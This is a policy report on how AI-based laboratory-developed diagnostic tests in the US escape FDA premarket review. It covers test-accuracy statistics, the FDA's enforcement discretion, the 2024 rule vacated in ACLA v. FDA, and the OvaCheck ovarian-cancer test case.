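# How AI-based laboratory-developed tests reach patients without FDA premarket review

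## What an AI-based laboratory-developed test is

In the United States, the same AI model can reach patients under two different sets of rules. A company that sells the model to laboratories as diagnostic software may need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, to review its evidence before the first sale. A laboratory that runs the model itself and sells doctors only the result is selling a service rather than a product, and it usually goes through no FDA review, even when the patients and the treatment decision are the same.

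The service is usually called a laboratory-developed test (LDT). The FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*, a 2024 page of questions and answers, defines an LDT as a test that a single clinical laboratory designs, makes and uses for patient care. The laboratory must hold a federal certificate and meet the federal requirements for high-complexity testing. The broader term is in vitro diagnostic (IVD), a product for testing samples from the human body, such as blood, saliva or tissue. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Clinical Tests* (2017) describes two routes to market. A manufacturer can make a kit and sell it to many laboratories, or one laboratory can develop a test and keep it in-house. For decades the FDA held that in-house tests were medical devices, like kits, but mostly chose not to apply the device rules to them, a policy it called enforcement discretion. In March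 2025 a federal court ruled that LDTs are not devices.

Laboratories use the label more loosely than the definition allows. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests*, the 2024 rule that the court struck down, explains in a footnote that it uses the phrase "IVDs offered as LDTs" because some tests sold as LDTs do not stay within a single laboratory from design to use. This could easily be true of an AI-based test, since one organisation can train a model and another can run it.

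In this report, an LDT is AI-based if a trained model produces all or a large part of the result. Developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those outcomes reasonably well. LDTs increasingly include AI software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025), which does not quantify the trend.

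### From the sample to the treatment decision

Suppose a doctor is unsure whether to add hormone therapy to radiation for a man with prostate cancer. The doctor orders a test to help decide (ArteraAI sells one for roughly this purpose), and the hospital sends tissue from the man's biopsy. A technician slices the tissue thinly, stains it and mounts it on glass slides, and a scanner turns each slide into a very large digital image. A model then analyses the images, an approach called computational pathology. A darker stain or a different scanner changes the colours in the images, which can affect the result because the images are the model's only input.

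The next step depends on the product. Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026), a consultancy's guide for software makers, lists jobs that pathology software can do, including sorting slides by priority, marking suspicious regions, and producing a diagnosis or prognosis. In this example, the model does the most consequential of these jobs, converting the image, perhaps with the man's age and blood results, into a single number, such as 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

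The developers have also picked a threshold for this score, say 0.5, and any score above it appears on the report as "high risk". Choosing the threshold requires a human judgement about which mistakes are worse. A pathologist or laboratory director then signs the report, and the laboratory sends it to the doctor, who may use it to decide whether the man should have months of hormone therapy, with its side effects. The person who signs can check that the slide belongs to the right patient and that the image is sharp, but has no practical way to recalculate the score by hand.

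Blood tests work the same way, but they start with a measurement instead of a scan. KidneyIntelX uses protein levels and health records to estimate the risk that a patient's kidney function will decline. Galleri screens for cancer using chemical marks on fragments of DNA.

Many laboratories use a locked model, whose weights stay the same until the laboratory releases a new version. A locked model's accuracy can still change after launch if the patients, samples or equipment change. This is called performance drift.

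### What it means for such a test to work

Unlike an implant, a diagnostic test harms patients through wrong results. The Congressional Research Service points out that a false negative can leave a disease badly managed, and a false positive can lead to treatment for a disease the patient does not have.

Three figures describe how often this happens. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, which is usually what a patient holding a positive report wants to know. It depends on how common the condition is:

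PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a laboratory runs a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the condition. The test correctly flags 180 of those 200 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so 69% of positive results are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 have the condition, the same test correctly flags 18 patients and wrongly flags 98, so only 16% of positive results are correct. This kind of drop can happen when a laboratory validates a model on patients from a specialist clinic and then sells it for general screening, where the condition is usually less common.

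Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that people generally treat a given test's sensitivity and specificity as stable across populations. That assumption is less reliable for an AI model, because a new scanner or an unfamiliar group of patients can shift the model's scores.

Regulators and insurers sort the evidence for a test into three categories. Analytical validity is the test's ability to measure its target accurately and reliably, a definition that *Evaluation of the validity and utility of genetic testing for rare diseases* (2010) applies to genes. A 2017 glossary from the National Academies defines clinical validity as a test's accuracy for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing a disorder or predicting the risk of one. It defines clinical utility as evidence that the test improves measurable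 outcomes and adds value in managing patients, compared with care without the test.

The prostate test has analytical validity if the same tissue gets the same score when the laboratory scans it again. It has clinical validity if men with high scores fare worse or respond better to hormone therapy. It has clinical utility if men do better because their doctors saw the score. A test can have both kinds of validity and still be useless, for instance if doctors would have made the same choices without it.

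The concept of analytical validity is hard to apply to AI scores. A laboratory can check a blood glucose reading against a reference method because the tube contains a true amount of glucose, but a piece of tissue contains no such quantity to check a score of 0.62 against. The laboratory can show that its score is repeatable, but only the patient's later history can show whether it was right.

### FDA review and laboratory certification

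Premarket review is the FDA's examination of a device's evidence before anyone may sell it. It has three main routes:

- In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- A De Novo request is for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk that has no earlier equivalent.
- Premarket approval is the most demanding route, for high-risk devices, and requires the manufacturer to show with scientific evidence of its own that the device is safe and effective.

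From 2017 to 2021 the FDA handled an average of 3,877 510(k)s, 66 De Novo requests and 73 major premarket approval applications a year across all devices, according to the economic analysis in its *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule* (2024). The agency expected that if it began reviewing LDTs, it would receive 267 De Novo requests a year from new LDTs alone, four times the existing total. Evidently it thought that many of these tests had no close equivalent among the devices it had already reviewed.

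Laboratories are regulated under a different law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, certifies laboratories under CLIA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA regulates the safety and effectiveness of a test, while CMS regulates the quality of laboratories and of the testing process. CMS therefore certifies the laboratory, not any particular AI model it uses.

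### Four ways to put a model into a test

Much depends on who owns the model and who runs it. There are four common arrangements.

- A company trains a model and runs it in a laboratory of its own. Doctors around the country send in specimens or slides, and the company sells them reports. The model never leaves the building.
- A hospital laboratory builds a model, often from its own archive of slides and records, and uses it on the hospital's patients.
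- A laboratory licenses software from an outside vendor and runs it on its own samples. Here a product does change hands, and the vendor looks much more like a device manufacturer.
- A data-only facility receives files, such as slide images or DNA sequences, and sends back an interpretation without ever handling the specimen.

The main subject here is companies and hospitals that run their own models, because they benefit most from the distinction between products and services. Even so, the distinction may not fully protect them. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in its briefing *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) that software inside an LDT may itself count as a device, but also finds that the FDA has done little to enforce this.

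Data-only facilities fit the existing categories worst. CLIA's rules recognise "distributive testing", in which two or more laboratories share the work behind one result, but the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) refers to laboratories sharing the same specimen or a portion of it. On a plain reading, an image file is neither. In July 2026 CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for public comments on data-only facilities. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) reproduces a passage in which CMS acknowledges that it has received inquiries about whether these facilities need a CLIA certificate, and that some of them may also be manufacturers of medical device software.

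A vendor can shift from supplying a tool to performing part of the test without changing its model. It goes some way toward this if it moves its software from the customer's computers to its own servers and starts returning finished interpretations. Innolitics advises companies to trace who receives the data, who controls updates and who releases the final result, since labeling a product "software only" in a contract does not settle who is doing the testing. These are the right questions, although they come from a consultancy advising potential clients.

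### What makes these tests opaque

The FDA was concerned about opaque tests well before the current generation of AI. Its draft guidance of 2006 and 2007, which it never finalised, singled out a class of LDTs whose results, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, were not transparent and which the doctor using them could not derive independently. An AI score fits that description well.

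Laboratories routinely estimate kidney function with a published equation that uses a blood measurement and the patient's age and sex, so a doctor who doubts the result can recalculate it. An AI-based LDT can prevent that kind of check in several ways. One is that a trained model may rely on combinations of pixels that do not correspond to any feature described in textbooks, whereas a pathologist grades a tumour by named features, such as the shape of the glands. Even the model's developers may be unable to say what biology, if any, the score reflects.

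A company can also keep the model's weights and training data secret, so outsiders cannot run the model on their own patients or find out which groups were scarce in the training data. The test report may give little more than a score and a risk category, so the doctor cannot tell from it whether the slide was unusual or the patient differs from those in the training data.

Disclosure would end the secrecy and a better report would help the doctor, but neither would make the features the model learned understandable. A model that people can't understand can still be accurate, and anyone with enough scores and patient outcomes can measure how accurate it is. Opacity is a problem in practice because it leaves outcome data as almost the only way to catch a bad model, and the laboratory selling the test often holds most of that data.

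The FDA did regard adding AI to a test as a significant technological change. Under the 2024 rule, existing LDTs would have been exempt from premarket review unless the laboratory altered them substantially. The agency's questions and answers listed adding AI or machine learning to a test's algorithm as an example of "significantly different technology" that would end the exemption. In 2024, the American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), the laboratories' trade body, wanted Congress to let laboratories make incremental AI improvements without a new review each time. The two positions are compatible in principle, but only if someone can say when an improvement stops being incremental.

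### How many there are

Nobody knows how many LDTs are on the market. The best available estimate is 79,114, from the FDA's economic analysis of its 2024 rule. The FDA extrapolated this figure from one state, New York, which reviews many LDTs itself. About 50 of the roughly 500 high-complexity laboratories in New York, or 10%, offered at least one state-approved LDT. The FDA applied that share to 11,808 high-complexity laboratories nationwide, estimated that 1,181 of them offered LDTs, and assumed an average of 67 tests at each.

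The FDA produced its range of 39,557 to 158,227 by halving and doubling the 10%, so the range is not a statistical margin of error. New York may also be a poor guide, because state review could discourage laboratories there from offering marginal tests, while the state's large academic centres could raise the number. Estimates of how many patients these tests reach are even less precise. The FDA assumed in the same analysis that between 3.9% and 45% of patients who have an IVD test have one that is an LDT.

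Nobody counts AI-based LDTs, and no public record shows whether there are a few dozen or several thousand. The FDA found no single source that lists LDTs of any kind. Its 2024 rule would have required, among other things, that laboratories list their tests with the agency, but the rule is no longer in effect.

### The checkpoints in order

An AI-based LDT that doesn't go through FDA premarket review is still subject to other checks. Some determine whether a laboratory may offer the test, and others only whether anyone will pay for it.

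1. The legal line between a device and a laboratory service, which determines whether FDA rules apply to the test or to the software inside it.
2. Federal certification of the laboratory under CLIA.
3. Review by New York State, for tests on patients there, and inspection by private accrediting bodies.
4. A billing code, and a price from Medicare, whose price list for laboratory tests is the Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule.
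5. Coverage decisions by private insurers and by Medicare's contractors, some of which assess the evidence through a shared programme called MolDX.

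## Why the FDA does not review most laboratory-developed tests

The FDA reviews diagnostic tests under its authority over medical devices, so it can review LDTs only if they are devices. The agency long maintained that LDTs are devices, but a federal judge in Texas ruled in 2025 that they are not.

### The 1976 law and enforcement discretion

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the FDA's main governing law, devices include instruments, apparatus, implements, machines, contrivances, implants and in vitro reagents, along with any "similar or related article" and any component, part or accessory, if they are intended to diagnose or treat disease. The definition does not mention who makes the article.

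In the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Congress built a full system of regulation on this definition, with three classes of device. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the FDA and reports of injuries. Class II devices also need controls written for their type, and class III devices need premarket approval. A new type of device that went on sale after 28 May 1976 starts in class III regardless of its risk. It stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it or finds it substantially equivalent to a device that does not need approval.

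If LDTs are devices, this default means that a hospital laboratory usually breaks the law when it devises a new test and uses it on patients without going to the FDA, because it has put an unauthorised device on the market.

The FDA did not enforce the law against laboratories. US agencies have wide freedom to choose which violations to pursue, and the FDA cited *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about its own enforcement powers, to support its choices. According to the FDA's 2024 rule, the policy on LDTs "developed as a matter of practice" rather than through a regulation.

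Not reviewing most laboratory-developed tests suited the laboratories of 1976. According to the FDA, those laboratories mostly made small numbers of tests for local patients, and skilled staff ran them by hand using components legally sold for clinical use. The pathologist who interpreted a result typically worked in the same institution as the patient's doctor. A company that uses its own AI model to score slides from hospitals across the country shares almost none of these features.

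*American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a 2026 chapter by Papagiannopoulos on the later lawsuit, describes the two sides' dispute over when the FDA first claimed authority over LDTs. The FDA told the court it had claimed this authority continuously since 1977. The judge found no such claim before 1992, when the agency included one in a draft compliance guide. After laboratories objected, the FDA dropped the draft and told them it had no plans to routinely use its power over "home-brew tests."

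The FDA repeated its claim of authority over LDTs in 1997, in a rule about ingredients that laboratories buy for their tests, but again did not regulate them. In 2014 it published a draft plan to phase in regulation over nine years. Two years later the House Appropriations Committee told it to stop work on the plan and pursue legislation with Congress, and in January 2017 the FDA set the plan aside. In 2020 the general counsel of its parent department, Health and Human Services, questioned in a memo whether the FDA had the authority, on the grounds that LDTs were services and not "goods or commodities".

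According to the FDA, its enforcement discretion did not cover tests for screening blood donors, tests for declared emergencies such as COVID-19, or tests sold to consumers without meaningful involvement by a health professional. The consumer exception does not apply to the AI-based tests described earlier, because doctors order them.

### The 2024 rule

On 6 May 2024 the FDA published a final rule to end its general practice of not enforcing device requirements for laboratory-developed tests. The regulation that defines in vitro diagnostic products (IVDs), 21 CFR 809.3(a), already called them devices, and the FDA added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The agency maintained that the addition only made explicit what the statute already meant. The practical change for laboratories would have come from the enforcement timetable that accompanied the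 new wording.

| Stage | Start | What the FDA would have expected of laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 May 2025 | Report adverse events, corrections and removals, and keep complaint files |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | Register, list their tests, and follow the rules on labelling and investigational use |
| 3 | 6 May 2027 | Follow quality-system rules, including controls on how they design tests |
| 4 | 6 November 2027 | Submit high-risk tests for premarket review |
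| 5 | 6 May 2028 | Submit moderate-risk and low-risk tests that need premarket review |

Even if the rule had survived, premarket review would have been the last requirement to take effect, and laboratories would not have needed it for their AI-based tests before November 2027, though they would have had to start listing their tests in May 2026. A laboratory that filed for premarket review by the deadline could have kept selling its test while the FDA reviewed it.

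The FDA's main argument for the change was that LDTs had come to resemble commercial test kits. Large companies now market them nationally, run them in high volume and use them to guide treatment for diseases such as cancer. The FDA also noted that many LDTs now depend on software to produce and interpret results, and warned that hackers could alter results or reach patients' genetic data through a laboratory's connected systems. The stages sorted tests by risk, so an AI-based test would have followed the same schedule as any other test of equal risk.

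The FDA used biotin, a common vitamin supplement, to illustrate how reports and listings can help it find faulty tests. Reports from several manufacturers showed that high doses of biotin were distorting the results of certain antibody-based tests, which a single laboratory might never have noticed. The FDA looked up the affected products in its device listings, and their manufacturers redesigned them. It had no such list of LDTs and acknowledged in 2024 that laboratories might still be selling tests with the same flaw. A scanner update that shifted AI scores at several laboratories would be hard to spot for the same reason.

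### Which tests the rule would have exempted

The FDA's original proposal, published in October 2023, had no exemption for tests already on sale. It drew more than 6,500 comments, some from laboratories warning that they would drop tests or close. In response, the FDA added several exemptions to the final rule. Together with those already in the proposal, the main ones were:

- Tests already on sale when the FDA issued the rule would have been exempt from premarket review and most quality-system rules, as long as laboratories did not change them significantly.
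- Tests with New York State approval would have been exempt from premarket review. The FDA expected this to spare about 12% of tests the cost of a submission.
- Tests for an unmet need would have had the same exemption as existing tests, if a laboratory inside a health system made them for that system's own patients. An unmet need meant that no available FDA-authorised test was suitable for the patient.
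- "1976-type" tests would have been exempt from all the device rules. These are manual tests that specialists perform in a single laboratory with components legally on sale for clinical use. Tests for matching organ transplants, forensic tests, and tests within the military and veterans' health systems had a similar exemption.

Few of these exemptions would have helped the maker of a new AI-based test. A test that depends on a model to produce its result is not manual, so it could not be a 1976-type test. The unmet-need exemption could have covered a model that a hospital built for its own patients, but only until the FDA authorised a suitable alternative. The FDA also said that better performance or a lower price would not count as an unmet need. A company selling scores nationally could have qualified for an exemption only if its test was old enough or had approval from New York. The rule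 would therefore have left most existing AI-based tests on the market without premarket review, but required review for new ones and for older tests to which a laboratory later added AI.

The FDA exempted existing tests largely because of cost. It expected a single premarket submission to cost between about $250,000 and $4.5 million, and it concluded that many laboratories would withdraw useful tests rather than pay. Using a 7% discount rate, the FDA estimated that the whole rule would cost $566 million to $3.56 billion a year over 20 years, with a central estimate of $1.29 billion. It estimated annual benefits of $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion, with a central estimate of $3.51 billion. Most of the benefit was less harm to patients from bad tests, which the FDA had to estimate without knowing what tests were on the market.

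### Whether a test is a thing or a service

ACLA, the laboratories' trade body, sued 23 days after the rule came out. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, filed its own suit in August 2024, and the courts combined the two in the Eastern District of Texas. Judge Sean Jordan ruled for the laboratories on 31 March 2025, five weeks before the rule's first stage was due to begin.

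Jordan described LDTs as in-house tests "developed, validated, and performed by trained professionals within a single clinical laboratory". This wording leans towards the laboratories' side, because something professionals perform sounds more like a service than an object.

He then turned to the statutory definition of a device. Instruments, machines, implants and the other items it names are all physical objects, so he read the catch-all word "article" as meaning a material thing too, and concluded that an LDT did not fit. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, he reasoned that a laboratory sells no physical product and transfers no ownership when it reports a result. He also thought that laboratories do not "manufacture" tests in the ordinary sense of the word, though he accepted that the equipment and materials they use are devices.

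The FDA's best answer was that a test is also a physical system. A laboratory selects reagents, instruments and other articles and combines them to produce a result. The FDA argued that this system was an "apparatus" or "contrivance" under the statute, whether a laboratory or a kit manufacturer assembled it, and that charging a fee for each test did not change what the system was made of. It also cited *United States v. Bacto-Unidisk*, a 1969 decision in which the Supreme Court read the same Act broadly and held that discs used in laboratories to choose antibiotics were drugs. But laboratories bought those discs as a product, so the decision did not settle the status of something a laboratory assembles itself.

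Jordan replied that the FDA's label "test system" conflated a set of articles that a company packages and sells, such as a COVID-19 test kit, with a collection of tools that laboratory staff use "in transient relationships to each other" to provide a service. He compared the laboratory to a radiologist, who relies on an X-ray machine but is not a device, and to a heart surgeon, whose operation does not become a device just because it involves instruments and sutures. He thought that on the FDA's reading, almost any medical procedure would count as manufacturing a device.

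These comparisons fit some tests better than others. A pathologist who grades a tumour by eye does much the same job as the radiologist. An AI company's test seems more like the X-ray machine, because the company applies the same model and threshold to every slide and the person who signs the report cannot recalculate the score. But the ruling depended on whether there was a physical product, and by that standard an AI-based test may be even further from a device than a chemical test, since its most important part is a file of weights. Jordan cited as precedent *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), which held that digital files sent electronically were not "articles" under a trade law. Papagiannopoulos notes that Jordan's reasoning could be relevant to the FDA's authority over diagnostic software and clinical uses of AI, although software that a company distributes raises separate questions.

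### CLIA and the silence of Congress

Jordan also concluded from the history of laboratory law that Congress had treated the safety of devices and the accuracy of laboratory testing as separate problems. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, a first law on laboratories in 1967, the device amendments in 1976 and CLIA in 1988. A 1988 House report on the CLIA bill described federal regulation of laboratories as consisting of two programmes, the 1967 law and Medicare, and did not mention the device law. Jordan reasoned that CLIA would have been "largely, if not entirely, pointless" if the FDA had already had power over LDTs.

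CLIA would still have had a purpose if LDTs were devices, because it covers every laboratory that tests human specimens, including those that run only FDA-reviewed kits. When a laboratory runs one of those kits, both CLIA and device law apply, and nobody regards either as pointless.

The FDA argued that the two laws complement each other in the same way for LDTs. CLIA covers how competently a laboratory performs a test, while device law covers whether the test's design gives clinically valid results. Even skilled staff cannot get clinically valid results from a test that measures something unrelated to the disease. Ropes & Gray criticise the court for not engaging meaningfully with this distinction, and point out that CLIA involves no meaningful review of clinical validity. They seem right about this gap in oversight, which is especially serious for an AI score because only patient outcomes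 can confirm its accuracy. The distinction is weaker as a legal argument, because Congress may have left clinical validity unregulated, and a judge cannot give the FDA a job just because no other agency has it.

Congress's failure to pass newer laws also counted against the FDA. A 2007 bill would have declared LDTs to be devices, and several versions of the VALID Act would have created a new route for FDA review, but none passed. The VITAL Act, which would have placed LDTs under CLIA and excluded them from the device law, also failed. The most likely explanation for failed bills on both sides is that Congress could not agree, which is poor evidence of what a different Congress meant in 1976.

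The argument about criminal law is more persuasive. Violations of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act can be crimes. If LDTs had been devices all along, Jordan wrote, tens of thousands of professionals had been openly breaking the law for decades, protected only by a policy that the FDA said it could withdraw at any time. The FDA itself had stressed in the rule that enforcement discretion did not make an unauthorised test legal. Jordan called the criminal-law argument "extra icing on a cake already frosted", so the ruling did not depend on it.

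### *Loper Bright* and the cancellation of the whole rule

When the FDA published its rule, courts still followed the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In June 2024, about a month after ACLA sued, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Papagiannopoulos suggests that the FDA might have won under the old approach. Perhaps it would have before a different judge, but Jordan thought the text was clear, and *Chevron* never protected an agency whose reading contradicted clear text.

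For the same reason, he did not rule on two of the laboratories' other arguments. One was that the rule was arbitrary. The other relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to take a step of great economic or political importance. The FDA had responded that the rule was an ordinary use of a power Congress had plainly given it.

Jordan still had to choose a remedy. He could have sent the rule back to the FDA for a better justification while leaving it in force, or protected only the laboratories that had sued. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, normally calls for vacatur, which cancels a rule for everyone. It lets judges leave a rule in force only in rare cases, after weighing how serious the rule's defects are and how much disruption cancelling it would cause.

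Jordan vacated the entire rule because the FDA lacked the authority to issue it, which a better explanation could not fix. He also found that the agency had identified no disruption that would justify keeping the rule, whereas its own analysis showed that the rule would affect more than 79,000 existing tests. He added that limiting the remedy to the plaintiffs would have been nearly impossible because their members ran so many laboratories. Papagiannopoulos notes that ACLA's members include Quest Diagnostics, Labcorp and Mayo Clinic Laboratories.

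### No appeal, and the old text restored

The Justice Department had kept defending the rule after the administration changed in January 2025, but the government did not appeal. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from a blood and biotherapies association that had opposed the rule, confirms this. On 19 September 2025 the FDA took the ten words back out of its regulations. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) calls the step "ministerial", meaning that it only carried out the court's order.

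In the same notice, the FDA estimated that ending the rule would save $1.44 billion a year in costs and forgo $3.72 billion a year in benefits (in 2024 dollars, at a 7% discount rate). By these central estimates, ending the rule leaves the country about $2.3 billion a year worse off. The FDA produced the figures by reversing its 2024 estimates, so they are not new evidence. It also cautioned that the ranges for costs and benefits overlap, so ending the rule could be a net gain, and that it had not counted any effect on innovation.

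### What the ruling binds and what it leaves open

The cancellation of the rule applies nationwide, but a district judge's reading of a statute does not bind other judges, even in the same district, and no appeals court has reviewed this one. The laboratories had also asked for an order forbidding the FDA to regulate laboratory testing services as devices. According to Ropes & Gray, Jordan only cancelled the rule and sent the matter back to the department. In theory, the FDA could still take action against a single laboratory in another state and argue its old position again.

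Papagiannopoulos reads the decision more broadly, arguing that it effectively rules out any new attempt to regulate LDTs as devices, whether by rule, guidance or enforcement, unless Congress passes a law. This overstates the formal reach of one district court's decision, but it is probably a good prediction, because laboratories could challenge a new rule in the same court and the government did not appeal this decision.

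The restored regulation also leaves open whether LDTs are devices. It again calls IVDs devices without mentioning laboratories, as it did during the decades of enforcement discretion. The trade magazine CLP described the outcome as a return to that policy, but if Jordan was right, LDTs were never devices and the FDA has no device rules to enforce against them. A future administration could end a policy of discretion on its own, but only Congress could give the FDA authority it lacks. The FDA's current web page on LDTs reports the ruling and the restored text without taking a position.

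The uncertainty could affect emergency tests, for example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA insisted that laboratories get emergency authorisation for their tests. Ropes & Gray argue that it can no longer do so if LDTs are not devices. But around the time the FDA restored the old text, it issued final guidance on enforcing its rules for LDTs and other IVDs in public health emergencies (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2025). The agency evidently does not think it has lost all authority over laboratory tests.

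Companion diagnostics help doctors decide whether a patient should receive a particular drug. The FDA has approved some of them as devices even though a laboratory runs the test and sells no kit. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks the ruling calls into question the FDA's authority to keep doing so. The FDA still has authority over kits that laboratories make and distribute, and the firm expects that authority to cover components they distribute, including software.

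Tests that involve more than one organisation are the hardest to classify. Jordan's definition specified a single laboratory, but he did not explain what would happen if one organisation developed a test and another performed it. Ropes & Gray doubt that the number of organisations matters, because a service is intangible no matter how many organisations provide it. That argument is weaker when one company supplies a finished AI model to another company's laboratory, because the model then looks much more like a product.

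## When the FDA still treats the software as a device

The 2025 ruling put laboratories' testing services outside the device rules, but not the products laboratories use to provide them. The FDA can still require review of diagnostic software that a company supplies to laboratories, test kits, sample-collection kits, and products labeled "research only" that a company actually sells for patient care. In each case the company supplies a product to someone else, so it can often avoid review by keeping the product and selling the test results instead. Correlogic Systems, a Maryland company, tried this in 2004 with OvaCheck, an early AI test for ovarian cancer.

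### OvaCheck

Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late, when it is hard to treat. In February 2002, Emanuel Petricoin of the FDA, Lance Liotta of the National Cancer Institute and colleagues, including two from Correlogic, reported in *The Lancet* what looked like a way to find it early from a blood sample. They used a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by the ratio of their mass to their electric charge and records the signal strength at each ratio. Each sample produced a spectrum of about 15,000 points.

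The researchers gave pattern-finding software the spectra of 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without. The software tried many small combinations of points in the spectra, kept the ones that best separated the two groups, and recombined them to look for better ones. The researchers then applied the best pattern to 116 new samples, although nobody knew which proteins its points represented. The pattern flagged all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage, and cleared 63 of the 66 women without cancer.

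Even if these figures were right, they would not have justified screening all women. If 1 in 2,500 women had the disease, a test this accurate would correctly flag 40 women in every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 4,500, so fewer than 1% of positive results would be correct. Correlogic planned to offer OvaCheck to women at high risk, among whom a larger share of positive results would be correct.

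The figures may have been wrong. The researchers had posted spectra from this and later experiments online, and outsiders reanalysed them. In 2003 James Sorace and Min Zhan showed that just two points in one dataset could separate the cancer samples from the others fairly well. One was at a ratio of 2.79, far too low to represent a blood protein, and they concluded that the experiment had introduced a difference between the groups. Keith Baggerly, Jeffrey Morris and Kevin Coombes compared three of the datasets in 2004 and found that patterns that worked in one experiment failed in the others. In one experiment the procedure seemed to have changed partway through. In another, the background noise alone distinguished cancer from non-cancer, which suggested that the team had processed the two groups differently.

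Software that searches for any difference between two groups will find one caused by sample processing as readily as one caused by a tumour. Testing the model on 116 held-back samples could not expose this problem if those samples had gone through the same processing. The reanalyses show that a model can pass a seemingly fair test for reasons unrelated to disease. They do not prove that OvaCheck itself would have failed, because the original team disputed parts of the criticism and Correlogic had developed OvaCheck separately from the government researchers.

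By then Correlogic had licensed its technology to two of the country's largest laboratory companies, Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp. Both intended to sell a "homebrew" test (an older name for an LDT) that used Correlogic's "computer artificial intelligence technology", according to *Correlogic Ovarian Cancer Test Market Advance Supported By NCI/FDA, Labs*, an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet.

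The FDA took about five months to settle on a position. In *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004), dated 18 February, Steven Gutman, who ran the agency's diagnostics office, told the company that the FDA had no record of reviewing such a test. Two weeks later, in *Letter to Laboratory Corporation of America* (2004), Gutman and Judy Yost of CMS told LabCorp they were unsure whether the test fell under CLIA alone or might also need FDA review. Correlogic argued that CLIA oversight was enough.

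Gutman rejected that argument on 12 July, in the FDA's *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004). The FDA would leave alone the testing service that Correlogic's own laboratory, LabCorp and Quest provided, but it considered the software a device because Correlogic intended it for diagnosing disease. As a new type of device, the software fell into class III by default and needed premarket approval. The FDA blacked out parts of the published letter that describe which software ran where, so it is unclear whether the agency objected only to the copies at LabCorp and Quest or also to software at Correlogic.

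Correlogic acted as though only the copies of its software mattered to the FDA. FDAnews' *Correlogic Alters OvaCheck to Avoid PMA Submission* (2004) reported that the company decided in August to bring the software in-house to avoid applying for approval. The software would have done the same analysis, but on Correlogic's own computers. The FDA never had to say publicly whether this change was enough to avoid the application, because Correlogic pulled back from its US launch. According to The Gray Sheet's *Correlogic's OvaCheck*, the company later looked for a European distributor for a version that measured eight proteins.

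### The drafts on tests a doctor cannot check

In September 2006 the FDA proposed reviewing certain algorithm-based tests as devices regardless of where the software was located, even if a single laboratory developed and ran them. Its draft guidance covered "in vitro diagnostic multivariate index assays", which use an algorithm to combine several measurements into one result.

The first draft covered results that a well-trained doctor could not interpret without information from the test's developer. It drew many critical comments, and one of the main complaints was that the definition was unclear, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Second Draft Version of IVDMIA Guidance* (2007). In the revised draft, the FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Multivariate Index Assays* (2007), a test had to meet two conditions to fall into the category:

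1. It combines the values of several variables, using an "interpretation function", into a single result for one patient, which the developer intends for diagnosis or treatment.
2. The way it reaches the result is not transparent, and the user cannot derive or verify the result independently.

The FDA's examples included tests that estimate breast cancer prognosis from the activity of many genes. It excluded the standard estimate of kidney function and the Framingham heart-risk score, whose formulas are public and familiar to doctors. It also excluded the "triple screen", a pregnancy blood test that combines three measurements, because doctors had long experience interpreting it. The category therefore depended partly on what doctors were used to, so a test might have left it over time without any change to its algorithm. Publishing a model's weights would probably not have been enough to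 take a test out of the category, since a doctor would still have needed the developer's data to know what a score meant for a patient.

The FDA singled out these tests for several reasons. The LDTs it had chosen not to regulate used standard ingredients, such as general-purpose reagents and equipment, and these tests' interpretation functions were not among them. Developers built the tests from observed correlations between measurements and outcomes, so neither the laboratory nor the doctor could tell whether the claims made for them were valid. Many of the tests also guided serious decisions. These reasons apply at least as strongly to current AI scores.

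In 2004 the FDA had sought to regulate only OvaCheck's software, not the testing service. Under the 2007 draft guidance it would have reviewed the whole system, from sample handling to the report. The developer's claims would have determined how demanding the review was. A score for the risk of a cancer returning might be class II, but the same score might need premarket approval if the developer claimed it predicted which patients should have chemotherapy. Laboratories already selling such tests would have had 12 months after the final guidance before the FDA enforced any requirements, and another six months if they applied for review in that time.

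The FDA never finalized either draft, and its reasons are poorly documented. It most plausibly decided to deal with all LDTs together. It held a public meeting on the whole category in 2010, and its 2014 draft plan sorted tests by risk rather than by the transparency of their algorithms. The definition would also have been hard to apply, because calculations range by degree from familiar to opaque.

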